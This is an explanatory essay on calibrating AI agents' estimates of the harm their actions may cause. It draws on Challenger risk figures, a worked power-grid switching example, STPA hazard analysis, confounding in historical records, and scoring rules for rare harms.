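# Training AI systems to give calibrated estimates of hazards and of the harm their own actions may cause

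## What it means for an acting AI system to be calibrated about hazards

Some AI systems take actions, such as steering cars, adjusting power grids, sending payments and editing files. Such a system can be built to estimate, before it acts, the probability that an action will cause a particular harm. Its estimates are calibrated if they match how often the harm occurs over many cases, so that about 2% of the actions it rates at 2% cause the harm. Operators want calibrated estimates so that they can set a limit on acceptable risk and hold the system to it. Research on how to train systems to make these estimates, and how to test and use them, draws on safety engineering, weather forecasting, statistics and machine learning.

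### The Space Shuttle

On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. Exhaust leaking from a solid rocket booster had burned through the external fuel tank (NASA, *Shuttle Fleet Left Mark in Space, Hearts*). The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compares the odds that people at NASA gave for losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put the odds at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put them at 1 in 100,000. If management were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

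The shuttle programme is over, so both estimates can be compared with its record. NASA's *The Space Shuttle* lists 135 missions between April 1981 and July 2011. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* records that 133 succeeded and two ended in the loss of the crew, or one loss in about 68 flights. The second loss was Columbia, in 2003. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%.

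The engineers probably underestimated the risk too. After the last Shuttle flights, NASA analysts reassessed the programme with a risk model that included what they had learned from the two accidents. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that they estimated a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk had not fallen appreciably by then. The 1 in 12 figure is itself an estimate, made with hindsight. But if it is anywhere near right, the engineers' odds in 1986 were several times too low, and the programme had only about a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger safely.

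NASA management settled on 1 in 100,000 despite evidence of much higher failure rates. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials set this record aside because those rockets had carried no people, and relied on "engineering judgment" instead. According to Jones, an earlier safety study had found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, and NASA then simply decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

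Officials also misread the near misses. Hot gas had eroded the boosters' rubber seals on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the depth at which a test seal had failed. They took this to show a safety factor of three, although the design allowed for no erosion. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from a safe first shot in Russian roulette. He suspected that management either wanted to reassure the government that paid for the programme or sincerely believed its own figure. Similar errors can arise in AI systems, because training can reward convenient estimates and a learning algorithm can, like NASA, mistake a clean record for evidence of safety.

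### Hazards, harm events and agents

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as an eroding seal or an overloaded power line. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adopts the engineer Nancy Leveson's stricter definition, which is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if it coincides with the worst conditions outside the system. This definition places the hazard in the part of the world that designers control. For example, they can choose a seal that survives the weather on launch day, even though they can't control the weather. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes hazard from risk, which covers how likely and how severe the harm is.

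A hazard is not definite enough to assign a probability to, so the system estimates the probability of a harm event, written H. A harm event is a bad outcome defined precisely enough that two people reading the records afterwards would agree on whether it occurred. For example, an overloaded power line is a hazard, but many overloaded lines never cause the harm event "customers lose supply within an hour".

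An agent is an AI system that chooses actions. Engineers call it a controller when it runs physical equipment. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, by which it chooses actions. The hazard estimate is the probability of H stated before the action, either by the agent itself or by a separate model that examines the agent's proposal. According to Dobbe, any controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, feedback about the state of the process, and a model of how the process behaves in order to be safe. Leveson found that accidents often happen when that model does not match the real process. A hazard estimate depends on the same model, so errors in the model carry over to the estimate.

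Many agents learn their policies by reinforcement learning. A designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a power grid, the number might be the money saved minus the damage done. The agent starts with a poor policy and makes a complete attempt at the task, called a rollout, usually in a simulator. A training algorithm adds up the rewards and adjusts the policy to make choices that preceded high totals more likely and those that preceded low totals less likely. This cycle repeats, often millions of times.

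This loop does not require the agent to produce a probability of harm. Some algorithms learn to predict total future reward, but that prediction is an average that combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. An expected loss of 10,000 euros could be a 1% chance of a million-euro outage or a certain repair bill of 10,000 euros. So an agent can learn to avoid a dangerous action without having a usable estimate of how likely that action is to cause harm.

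### An AI that switches power lines

In a hypothetical regional power grid, an AI controller can switch lines in and out of service, which reroutes the current. Each switch saves 2,000 euros on average by easing congestion. But switching one line out pushes its load onto others, and if one of those fails, customers may lose supply. Let H be the event that customers lose supply within an hour of the switch, and suppose such an outage costs 1,000,000 euros.

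If p is the probability of H given that the controller switches, and staying put carries no gain and no added risk, switching pays on average when

2,000 > p × 1,000,000,

that is, when p is below 0.2%. Now suppose the controller puts the risk at 0.1% and the truth is 1%. By its own estimate each switch earns 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 euros. In fact each switch earns 2,000 − 10,000, a loss of 8,000 euros on average. The operators might not notice for some time, because even at a true risk of 1% there is a 37% chance that a hundred switches in a row will pass without an outage.

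The opposite mistake, overestimating the risk, costs less. A controller that puts the risk at 1% when it is really 0.1% does not switch the line and forgoes 1,000 euros each time. If the true risk is 0.1%, an estimate of 0.01% costs nothing, because the controller switches the line just as it would with a correct estimate. The cost of an error depends on whether it moves the estimate across the threshold, and in which direction.

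### Calibration without skill

Write q for the hazard estimate. Calibration means that for every value p that the system gives,

P(H | q = p) = p.

Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate calibration with a program that reads eye scans. Of the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten should show a diseased retina. Calibration applies to groups of cases with the same estimate, and it is easy to achieve. A forecaster who knows the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, can give that figure every time and be perfectly calibrated without looking at any of the cases.

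Suppose the grid controller considers 10,000 possible switches, of which 100 would cause an outage, so the base rate is 1%. Of the 10,000, 9,000 are quiet cases, and only 9 of those would cause an outage. The other 1,000 are on heavily loaded lines and account for the remaining 91 outages. If the controller always applied the 0.2% threshold, three ways of estimating the risk would lead to the following results.

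| Estimate for quiet / loaded lines | Calibrated? | Switches made | Outages | Net result, euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 1% | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% / 9.1% | yes | 9,000 | 9 | +9 million |
| 0.01% / 0.1% | no | 10,000 | 100 | −80 million |

The controller that always states the base rate never switches anything, so it is useless to the operators. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that end in harm than to those that do not. The estimates in the last row have as much discrimination as those in the middle row, since they sort the lines into the same two groups. They would still lead to serious harm, because the estimate for the loaded lines is about 90 times too low, which puts it below the threshold for switching. A controller that decides by comparing a probability with a threshold needs both calibration and discrimination.

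Two equal estimates can rest on very different knowledge. A controller may put the chance of an outage at 0.5% because a thousand similar switching operations caused five outages, or it may be guessing about a line it has never operated. The guess involves much more epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced by more evidence. If only average harm matters and the controller must choose at once, it should make the same choice in both cases. If it can first run a simulation or ask an engineer, checking is much more valuable for the guess, because the answer might change that estimate substantially.

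The Space Shuttle illustrates how much risk an analysis can miss. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. The gap came mainly from dangers that became clear only through the Challenger and Columbia accidents. A careful analysis in 1986 would have been much more accurate than management's figure but would still have missed most of the risk.

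Leveson goes further and concludes from such cases that probability may not be the best way to understand safety at all. Dobbe applies this to AI, arguing that a single number or reward function combines many dangerous scenarios without specifying any of them, and that making a bad outcome less likely does not guarantee safety. Designers, on this view, should expect the model to fail and focus on the constraints and fail-safe devices around it. This is good advice for anyone tempted to treat a hazard estimate as a safeguard, but the estimate is still needed. Every switch in the grid carries some risk, and so may every refusal to switch when the lines are congested. Somebody has to weigh these risks, and a controller that does so without stating a probability still relies on an implicit one.

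### From rain forecasts to software agents

Meteorologists were the first to work seriously on calibration. For a long time they credited W. E. Cooke, writing in 1906, with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, but *The Early History of Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) reported that some of the reasoning was older. How to judge forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because people couldn't agree on how to measure a forecast's quality, when *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide. As a result, meteorology became the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts that people had evaluated in detail, as *Probability forecasting in meteorology* points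 out.

Calibration is easier for a weather forecaster than for an AI system that controls a power grid. Rain is common, the forecaster learns within a day whether it fell, and the forecast doesn't affect the weather. Grid outages are rare, and the system's own choices help cause them. When it decides not to switch a line, no one learns what would have happened if it had.

Neural networks brought a different difficulty, because their scores look like probabilities but may not be calibrated. A network that classifies images gives each possible label a score, and the scores add up to one. Rudner and Toner warn against reading these scores as probabilities, because training aims at correct labels. Training also penalises confident mistakes on the training data to some extent, but that does not necessarily make the scores calibrated, and a score of 99.9% need not be more trustworthy than one of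 95%. The network also has no "none of the above" option, so if it is shown a squashed bug where a handwritten digit should be, it must still divide its whole score among the ten digits. Researchers can get good calibration in the laboratory on cases like those used in training. Calibration becomes less reliable under distribution shift, when the cases met in use differ from the earlier ones, as when a car that learned to drive in San Francisco encounters snow in Boston.

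Language models have all these problems and some new ones. Rudner and Toner describe a conversation in which ChatGPT named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, then the sailfish, then the falcon again. Assigning a probability to a language model's answer is difficult because the model scores individual words and can phrase one correct answer in many ways.

Once a language model can operate other software, the task is to predict what a command will do rather than whether a sentence is true. *CASEL* (2026) deals with agents that issue tool calls, which are commands to other programs. It estimates the probability that a proposed call is wrong and multiplies this by how bad the consequences would be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The product helps determine whether the agent should go ahead, check first, try the call in a sandbox, ask the user a question, seek approval or drop the call.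 The arithmetic is the same as in the grid example, with more options, but the probability is of error rather than harm. Some wrong calls do no damage, and a valid call can do a lot.

*CORA* (2026), a method for agents that operate phone apps, uses past cases with known outcomes to set a cutoff on a risk score, and the agent carries out only the actions that score below it. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, the average rate at which the agent carries out harmful actions stays within a limit the user chooses, such as 1%, even if the score is badly calibrated. This guarantee applies only to the average, so it doesn't give the user a reliable probability that a particular action will be harmful.

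An agent can therefore keep its overall rate of harm low without being able to say how dangerous any one action is. It can also rank dangers correctly but put the wrong numbers on them, or give accurate estimates in a simulator but not on a real grid. Which of these abilities have researchers managed to train, and in what systems?

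## Specifying which harm, over what time and given which action

Suppose the grid operators ask their controller "is this switch dangerous?" and it answers "2%". Nothing that happens afterwards could show the answer to be right or wrong, because nobody has settled which harm the 2% refers to, how soon it would have to follow, or what the controller does after the switch. Before anyone can train or test a hazard estimate, they need a target that they can later score:

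P(H within T | history, a, π).

T is the time span. The history is everything the controller has observed by the time it chooses, a is the action it is considering, and π is the policy that the agent, or a fallback such as a human operator, follows afterwards.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a model advises doctors on treatment. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, ask modellers to specify, before fitting a model, which patients it is for, when doctors will consult it, which treatments are on offer, which outcome counts and by when, and which measurements doctors will have at that moment. In their formula the doctor imposes the treatment, so the risk is what would follow if this patient received it, whatever such patients usually receive. Likewise, "given a" in the formula above means "if the controller carries out a". This differs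 from how often harm followed a in the past, which can be several times smaller.

### Deriving harm events from a hazard analysis

Engineers can get candidates for H from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In the method described in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), analysts first ask what the system's stakeholders value and turn each value into a loss, such as loss of life or loss of power generation. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses, map which controller commands what, and examine each command for ways it could cause a hazard. A controller can fail to give a command when it is needed, give it when doing so causes harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. Analysts call a command, or the lack of one, an unsafe control action if it would lead to a hazard in a particular context under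 the worst conditions.

A full description of an unsafe control action has five parts. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic brake controller (source) provides (type) a brake command (action) during a normal takeoff (context), and the aircraft slows down when it is too late to abandon the takeoff (hazard). A power grid example might be a controller that switches out a line while the parallel line is near its limit, which overloads the parallel line. These descriptions supply much of the formula, since the command is a, the context is part of the history, and the hazard helps define H. Engineers still have to add the time span and the later policy.

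The handbook also warns against using the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is circular, whereas anyone with the radar data can check whether two aircraft broke the minimum separation. An H such as "the agent does something harmful" is also circular.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, applied STPA to a language-model agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room but reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. The user values privacy, so the loss is a leak of private information. They turn this into a rule that software can check: unless the user approves it, no email may contain details of an event that the recipient isn't attending. A breach of that rule would be a good choice of H. Doshi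 and colleagues prefer blocking such emails to estimating how likely they are, and blocking is better where software can reliably recognise a forbidden action. But their scheme also lets a tool label data "unsure", in which case the agent asks the user. A probability would be useful there, because people who get too many such questions stop reading them.

STPA is a worst-case method and does not supply the probability. The *STPA Handbook* tells analysts to list an unsafe control action even if a safeguard would probably catch it, so someone has to find out separately how often each listed event occurs. *Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification* (Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues, 2023) connects the two tasks by deriving hazards for a voltage controller on a local grid and then specifying experiments to test the findings. *STAMP/STPA Informed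 Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) notes that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. A controller could therefore be calibrated for every H on its list and still cause an unlisted harm.

Deciding how much to include in one H takes judgement. In their running example of childbirth, Luijken and colleagues combine death and admission to intensive care, for mother or baby, into one outcome. They concede that separate risks might be more useful when doctors must weigh the mother's health against the baby's. On the grid, an H that covers both a ten-minute outage in one village and a day without power in a city has no single cost, so the controller couldn't use it to set a threshold.

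### Failing a task and causing harm

Many agents can state their chance of success, but subtracting this from one does not give the risk of harm, because a hazard can occur even when the agent succeeds. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated delivery drone to fly through a forest, with a requirement to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In 20 attempts to get past a single tree in still air, the drone succeeded every time but still broke the separation limit.

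The success rate fell to 90% with a cluster of three trees, and to 55% with one tree and a wind of 9 metres per second. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy around obstacles like those in training and in winds up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion is generous, because the drone failed 5% of the time at 4.5 metres per second and flew too close to obstacles even in still air. They proposed a new penalty for flying too close but have not reported whether it worked.

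It is just as common for a system to fail at its task without causing harm. A drone that lands early because the wind is rising fails to deliver its parcel but hurts nobody. If its designers train it to predict failure and then limit the predicted failure rate, they will discourage this caution. Simulator signals can also combine harm with other outcomes. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes how Grid2Op, a widely used power grid simulator, uses the same signal to mark the end of an episode whether it ran its normal course or ended in a blackout. Anyone who used that signal as H would count normally completed episodes as harmful.

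### The time span, the later policy and the available information

A short time span makes it easier to connect a harm to an action and gives the controller its answer sooner, but it misses harm that takes longer to develop. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) points out that grid operators' actions also affect the future state of the grid and which actions remain available. A switch at noon might cause no outage by one o'clock and still leave the operators without a good option at the evening peak. Luijken and colleagues suggest that it may make sense for a model that updates its prediction every hour to predict only the next hour. They add that an early warning sign, such as a baby's lack of oxygen, may then be a better outcome to predict than the final harm.

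The policy followed after an action can change the estimated risk as much as the action does. In *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020), van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues used Dutch records of 2,045 dialysis patients to estimate the ten-year risk of death for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis. The risk was 59–62% if nobody received a kidney transplant, and 43% if transplants stayed as available as in recent years. The risk of dying before getting a transplant was 34%. A patient who asks about the risk of dying could be given any of these figures. They also cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis, five of which came with no account of how they dealt with transplants, so nobody can tell what those five models' percentages mean.

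In the childbirth example, Luijken and colleagues define several risks for the same first decision, to start labour with a vaginal delivery. One is the risk if the woman continues with it whatever happens. Another is the risk if doctors perform a caesarean section as soon as the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal, and a third is the risk if they decide as they usually do. The third is closest to practice, but it is valid only in hospitals whose doctors intervene in much the same way as those in the data. An AI agent has the same problem whenever its developers retrain it or its owners change the night staff, because π changes and earlier estimates may no longer hold.

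The history should contain only what the agent will know when it chooses. A developer working from finished logs can easily include a reading that arrived a minute after the switch. The available information also determines which estimate is correct. If a switch carries a 0.1% risk in some hours and a 5% risk in others, a controller that can tell the two kinds of hour apart should give those two figures. A controller that can't should give their average, weighted by how often it would switch in each kind of hour.

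### The extra risk over doing nothing

The earlier grid calculation assumed that leaving the line in service carried no risk. On a congested afternoon that may be false. If p₁ is the risk of an outage after switching and p₀ the risk after leaving the line alone, switching pays on average when

2,000 > (p₁ − p₀) × 1,000,000,

so the 0.2% threshold now applies to the difference. Suppose p₁ is 5%. If p₀ is 4.9%, switching adds only 0.1 percentage points and is worth doing, though a controller with a limit of 0.2% on absolute risk would refuse. If p₀ is 8%, switching prevents three outages in every hundred such afternoons, and the refusal is the dangerous choice.

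"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. It could mean leaving the grid alone for the whole hour, or for five minutes before the controller chooses again. The 2026 grid study uses a version of the second definition. Its learned agent acts only when an indicator shows the grid is close to its limits, and the grid otherwise runs without intervention.

Absolute risk is easier to check than extra risk. Operators can score p₁ against whether an outage followed in the hours when the controller switched, and p₀ against whether one followed in the hours when it held back. But they can never observe both outcomes for the same hour, so they can't check the extra risk, p₁ − p₀, in the same way. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* makes the same distinction in medicine, where a risk prediction describes what tends to happen to similar patients and a predicted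 treatment effect describes what the treatment changes. If the two sets of hours already differed before the controller acted, p₁ and p₀ can each be calibrated on their own hours and the difference between them can still be wrong.

### Risk per action and risk per year

A risk of 1 in 10,000 per action sounds small. An agent that takes 10,000 independent actions at that risk has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

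of causing harm at least once. If that is a year's work and the owners want no more than a 1% chance of any harm in the year, each action must carry a risk of about one in a million.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, observe that the probability may look low if the event is defined as "this interaction causes harm" and high if it is defined as "some interaction causes harm this year". The Act leaves part of the assessment to the companies that provide or deploy the systems, so a company could choose the definition that puts its product in a lower risk class. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and recommend requiring estimates under several definitions.

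Converting between units takes some care. The 63% assumes that harms are independent. If they came in batches of ten, say because one storm brings down several lines, the expected number over 10,000 actions would still be one, but the chance of any harm would be only about 10%. Time spans can also overlap. If a controller acts every five minutes and each time predicts outages within the next hour, about twelve of its estimates will cover any given outage, so adding them up would count that outage about twelve times.

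### Why records of past actions mislead

Suppose that switching a line carries a 0.1% risk of an outage in calm hours and 5% in strained ones, and that leaving the line alone is again free of risk. Experienced operators knew this and made 99% of their switches in calm hours. The rate of outages in their records is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%.

Developers now train an agent on these records, which don't mention strain. The agent learns that switching carries a 0.15% risk. A test on records held back from training would find this estimate perfectly calibrated. Since 0.15% is below the 0.2% threshold, the agent switches whenever it has the chance, at any hour. If 10% of those hours are strained, the rate at which it causes outages is

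0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%,

about four times its estimate. Over 10,000 switches it would cause 59 outages and lose 39 million euros. An agent that could see the strain and switched only in calm hours would earn 9 million.

The records were misleading because the operators had good judgement. Strain influenced both their choice and the outcome, so a low outage rate after switching partly reflects when they chose to switch. The same pattern has appeared in hospital records. In one set, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A program trained on those records learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. If a hospital had followed that rule and sent asthma patients home, they would have lost the care that had lowered their death rate.

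### Data that identify the effect of the action

If the records include strain, analysts can correct for it by estimating the risk separately for calm and strained hours, then averaging the two in the proportions the new agent will meet, which gives 0.59%. Van Geloven and colleagues set out three conditions for this kind of correction. The records must include enough of the factors that influenced both the choice and the outcome to account for the link between them (exchangeability). They must contain examples of the action in every kind of situation where the agent might take it (positivity). The recorded action must also be the same as the one the agent would take (consistency). This last condition would fail if, for instance, human operators always phoned a neighbouring control room before switching and the agent did not.

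The first condition is the hardest to meet, and developers can't tell from the records alone whether it holds. Van Geloven and colleagues say that only the people who made the decisions can confirm what they were based on, so developers should interview the operators. Positivity is a problem even in this simple example, because only 100 of the 10,000 recorded switches were in strained hours. About five of those led to an outage, which is compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If the operators had never switched under strain, the records would contain no information about the risk of doing so.

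An experiment removes the need to know why operators chose as they did. If a coin toss decides whether to switch, both options will have similar proportions of calm and strained hours, so the difference in outages is due to the switch. But a hundred random switches in strained hours would cause about five outages, at a million euros each. Operators could reasonably randomise only where they consider both options acceptable, and the result would apply only to similar cases. Records and experiments can also be combined. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) discusses a method that uses treatment effects from clinical trials to correct risk models when patients began treatment after the prediction.

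In a simulator, unlike in a hospital or on a real grid, developers can save the state of the grid, switch the line, run the next hour, then restore the same state and run the hour again without the switch. Repeating this thousands of times gives estimates of both p₁ and p₀ for the same hour, including strained hours when no operator would risk an experiment. The estimates are only as accurate as the simulator, and Senczyszyn and colleagues caution that real flights may reveal failures that their simulated flights could not.

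This distinction is well known in medicine, but practice still lags behind. The review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* finds that most available models in its field predict how patients will fare under usual care, so doctors can't use them to choose a treatment. It calls for interventional trials before anyone uses such models for that purpose.

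## Measuring calibration when harm is rare

Once developers have chosen H, the time span and the later policy, they can compare a controller's estimates with what happens. The tools for this come largely from weather forecasting and suit events about as common as rain. When harm is rare, a dangerous controller may score almost as well as a good one.

### From records to scores

Testers start by recording, for each case i, the estimate q_i that the controller stated before acting and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if H followed and 0 if it did not. They have to leave out actions that the controller declined, unless they can carry out every action in a simulator. Suppose the cases are the 10,000 switches from the earlier example, with 9 outages in 9,000 quiet cases and 91 in 1,000 cases on loaded lines.

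Next they put cases with similar estimates into groups. Group k has n_k of the N cases, an average estimate q_k and an observed frequency of harm o_k. A reliability diagram plots o_k against q_k. A calibrated controller's points lie on the diagonal, and a point above the diagonal means that harm is more frequent than the controller estimated. One of the earlier controllers estimated the risk at 0.01% for quiet lines and 0.1% for loaded lines, when the true figures were 0.1% and 9.1%, so both its points lie above the diagonal. On axes that run from 0 to 100%, the point for quiet lines would appear to lie on the diagonal, so the diagram needs logarithmic axes when harm is rare.

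The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance of the points from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |o_k − q_k|.

The Brier score and the log score need no groups. They average over single cases:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (q_i − y_i)²

Log score = (1/N) Σ [y_i ln q_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − q_i)].

A lower Brier score is better, as is a log score closer to zero. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster who can't influence the outcome does best on average by stating its true belief.

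In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score. If all cases in a group share the same estimate and o is the base rate,

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(q_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The sum on the left measures miscalibration and is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The middle sum is the resolution, which improves the score and grows as the forecaster separates dangerous cases from safe ones. The last term, o(1 − o), is the base-rate variance, which depends only on how common the harm is.

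AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a random case that ended in harm had a higher estimate than a random case that did not, with ties counting as half. A risk-coverage curve uses the same ranking to show how risk changes with coverage. If the controller acts only when its estimate is below a cutoff, coverage is the share of cases in which it acts, and risk is the rate of harm among them. If the controller separates quiet lines from loaded ones, operators can choose between a risk of 0.1% at 90% coverage and 1% at full coverage. They have no such choice if it gives every line the same estimate, because any cutoff then makes it act on all the lines or none.

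Both measures need care with agents that take many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) points out that the risk-coverage curve leaves out what is lost when an agent stops halfway through a task. AUROC can also be high merely because longer attempts fail more often and confidence scores tend to fall with length.

### Ordinary scores at low base rates

These are the results for the three controllers from the earlier example:

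| Estimate for quiet / loaded lines | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC | Net result, euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 1% | 0 | 0.00990 | −0.056 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1% / 9.1% | 0 | 0.00917 | −0.038 | 0.91 | +9 million |
| 0.01% / 0.1% | 0.0098 | 0.00998 | −0.071 | 0.91 | −80 million |

The controller that loses 80 million euros has an ECE of less than one percentage point, which would be excellent on exam questions. Its Brier score is only 0.8% worse than the score of the controller that never switches anything. The base-rate variance, 0.0099, is the same for all three controllers and much larger than the differences between their Brier scores.

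Lin and colleagues warn that the number and width of the groups can change which of two methods has the lower ECE. With the common choice of ten groups, each ten percentage points wide, all the estimates in the table would fall into the 0–10% group. A controller that rated quiet lines at 1.1% and loaded lines at 0.1% would rank the risks in the wrong order, but its average estimate would be 1.0%, exactly the base rate, so its ECE with these groups would be zero. With a threshold of 0.2%, it would switch only the loaded lines, cause 91 outages and lose 89 million euros. Groups whose limits rise by factors of ten, such as 0.01–0.1% and 0.1–1%, make that error easier to detect, but each group needs many cases. In a group of 100 cases with a true risk of 1%, chance alone puts the observed frequency about 0.7 percentage points away from the true risk on average, which ECE counts as miscalibration.

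Suppose that harm follows 1 action in 1,000. A forecaster that always predicts zero has an expected Brier score of 0.001. One that always predicts the base rate has an expected score of 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999, which is 0.1% better. In a test of 1,000 cases, there is a 37% chance that no harm occurs, and the forecaster that always predicts zero then gets a perfect score.

The log score is more sensitive to these errors. A forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty the first time harm occurs. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster that says 1 in 10,000 has an expected log score 18% worse than the best possible, but an expected Brier score only 0.08% worse. The lower estimate is still penalized only in the few cases that end in harm, so it would score better on a test with no such cases.

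AUROC has a different weakness: it ignores the base rate. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of the actions that would cause harm and goes off for only 5% of the rest. It discriminates well, but if only 1 in 1,000 actions would cause harm, about 98% of its alarms are false. Operators who see only the AUROC would not expect so many false alarms.

### How many harm-free cases are enough

When a test ends without any harm, testers can still put an upper limit on the risk. If the true risk per case is p and the n cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

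p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Any higher risk would have produced at least one harm with a probability above 95%. To support "at most 1 in 10,000" with this confidence, testers need about 30,000 harm-free cases. If one harm does occur, they need about 47,000 cases for the same claim.

The space shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last flight. That record could only show that the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight was at most about 1 in 8. To support management's figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss. For the grid controller, 100 switches without an outage put the upper limit on the risk per switch at 3%, fifteen times the 0.2% threshold at which switching is no longer worthwhile. Lowering the limit to that threshold would take 1,500 switches without an outage.

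An upper limit is also a weaker result than calibration. To show that events rated at 1 in 10,000 happen about that often, testers have to see some of them. The relative standard error of an observed frequency is about one divided by the square root of the number of harms, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 harms, or a million cases. The controller must have rated all of those cases at about 1 in 10,000, so easier cases with lower ratings don't count.

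### Steps of one rollout are not separate cases

An agent that works through a task in 100 steps can state 100 hazard estimates per rollout, so 300 rollouts can produce 30,000 estimates. But the steps of one rollout share the same weather, the same network and often the same early mistake. If the danger depends mostly on such shared conditions, the test has sampled them only 300 times. When none of the 300 rollouts causes harm, testers can safely claim a risk of at most 1% per rollout, but not the 1 in 10,000 per step they would get by counting each step as a separate case.

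Dependence also breaks the obvious way to get from risk per step to risk per rollout. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps whose success depends on a single coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that says 50% at both steps is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying its two estimates gives a 25% chance that both succeed. If heads means success at both steps, the true chance is 50%. If the second step succeeds only on tails, it is zero. In general, for two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

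P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Lin and colleagues also measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed when all earlier steps had succeeded. Multiplying the average success rates therefore underestimated the agents' reliability beyond the first few steps. In tests where models answered chains of questions, only one of four conditions showed this link, and it was weak. So testers can't assume that one standard correction works for all tasks.

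Multiplication is valid if each factor takes the past into account. Let λ_t be the probability of harm at step t given that no harm has occurred before. The chance of finishing T steps without harm is then exactly

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T).

Later factors are harder to estimate because they rest on fewer rollouts. If harm ends 5% of the remaining rollouts at each step, only about 80 of 1,000 will reach step 50. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting calibration separately for each stage of a task, along with the number of rollouts that reached it. In their tests of up to 50 steps, pooling all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late ones.

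### Tail calibration

So far we have treated H as an event that either happens or doesn't, but harm also varies in size, and most of the damage may come from a few very large events. To account for this, a controller can forecast a probability distribution over the amount of harm, such as the amount of energy that customers fail to receive.

Such a forecast can be well calibrated overall but wrong about extremes. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) build on a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably detect a forecast with the wrong tail, and show that combining several rules doesn't help. A forecaster can distort the probabilities so far out in the tail that the average score barely changes. They therefore propose checking directly whether the forecast correctly predicts how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t, and by how much.

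Let Y be the energy lost after a switch and F(t) the forecast probability that Y is at most t. Testers check occurrence by dividing the number of times that Y exceeded t by the number that the forecasts implied:

occurrence ratio = (number of cases with Y > t) / Σ (1 − F_i(t)).

If the forecasts for 10,000 switches imply 20 losses above 100 megawatt-hours and 60 occur, the ratio of observed to predicted losses is 3, so the controller has underestimated how often large outages happen.

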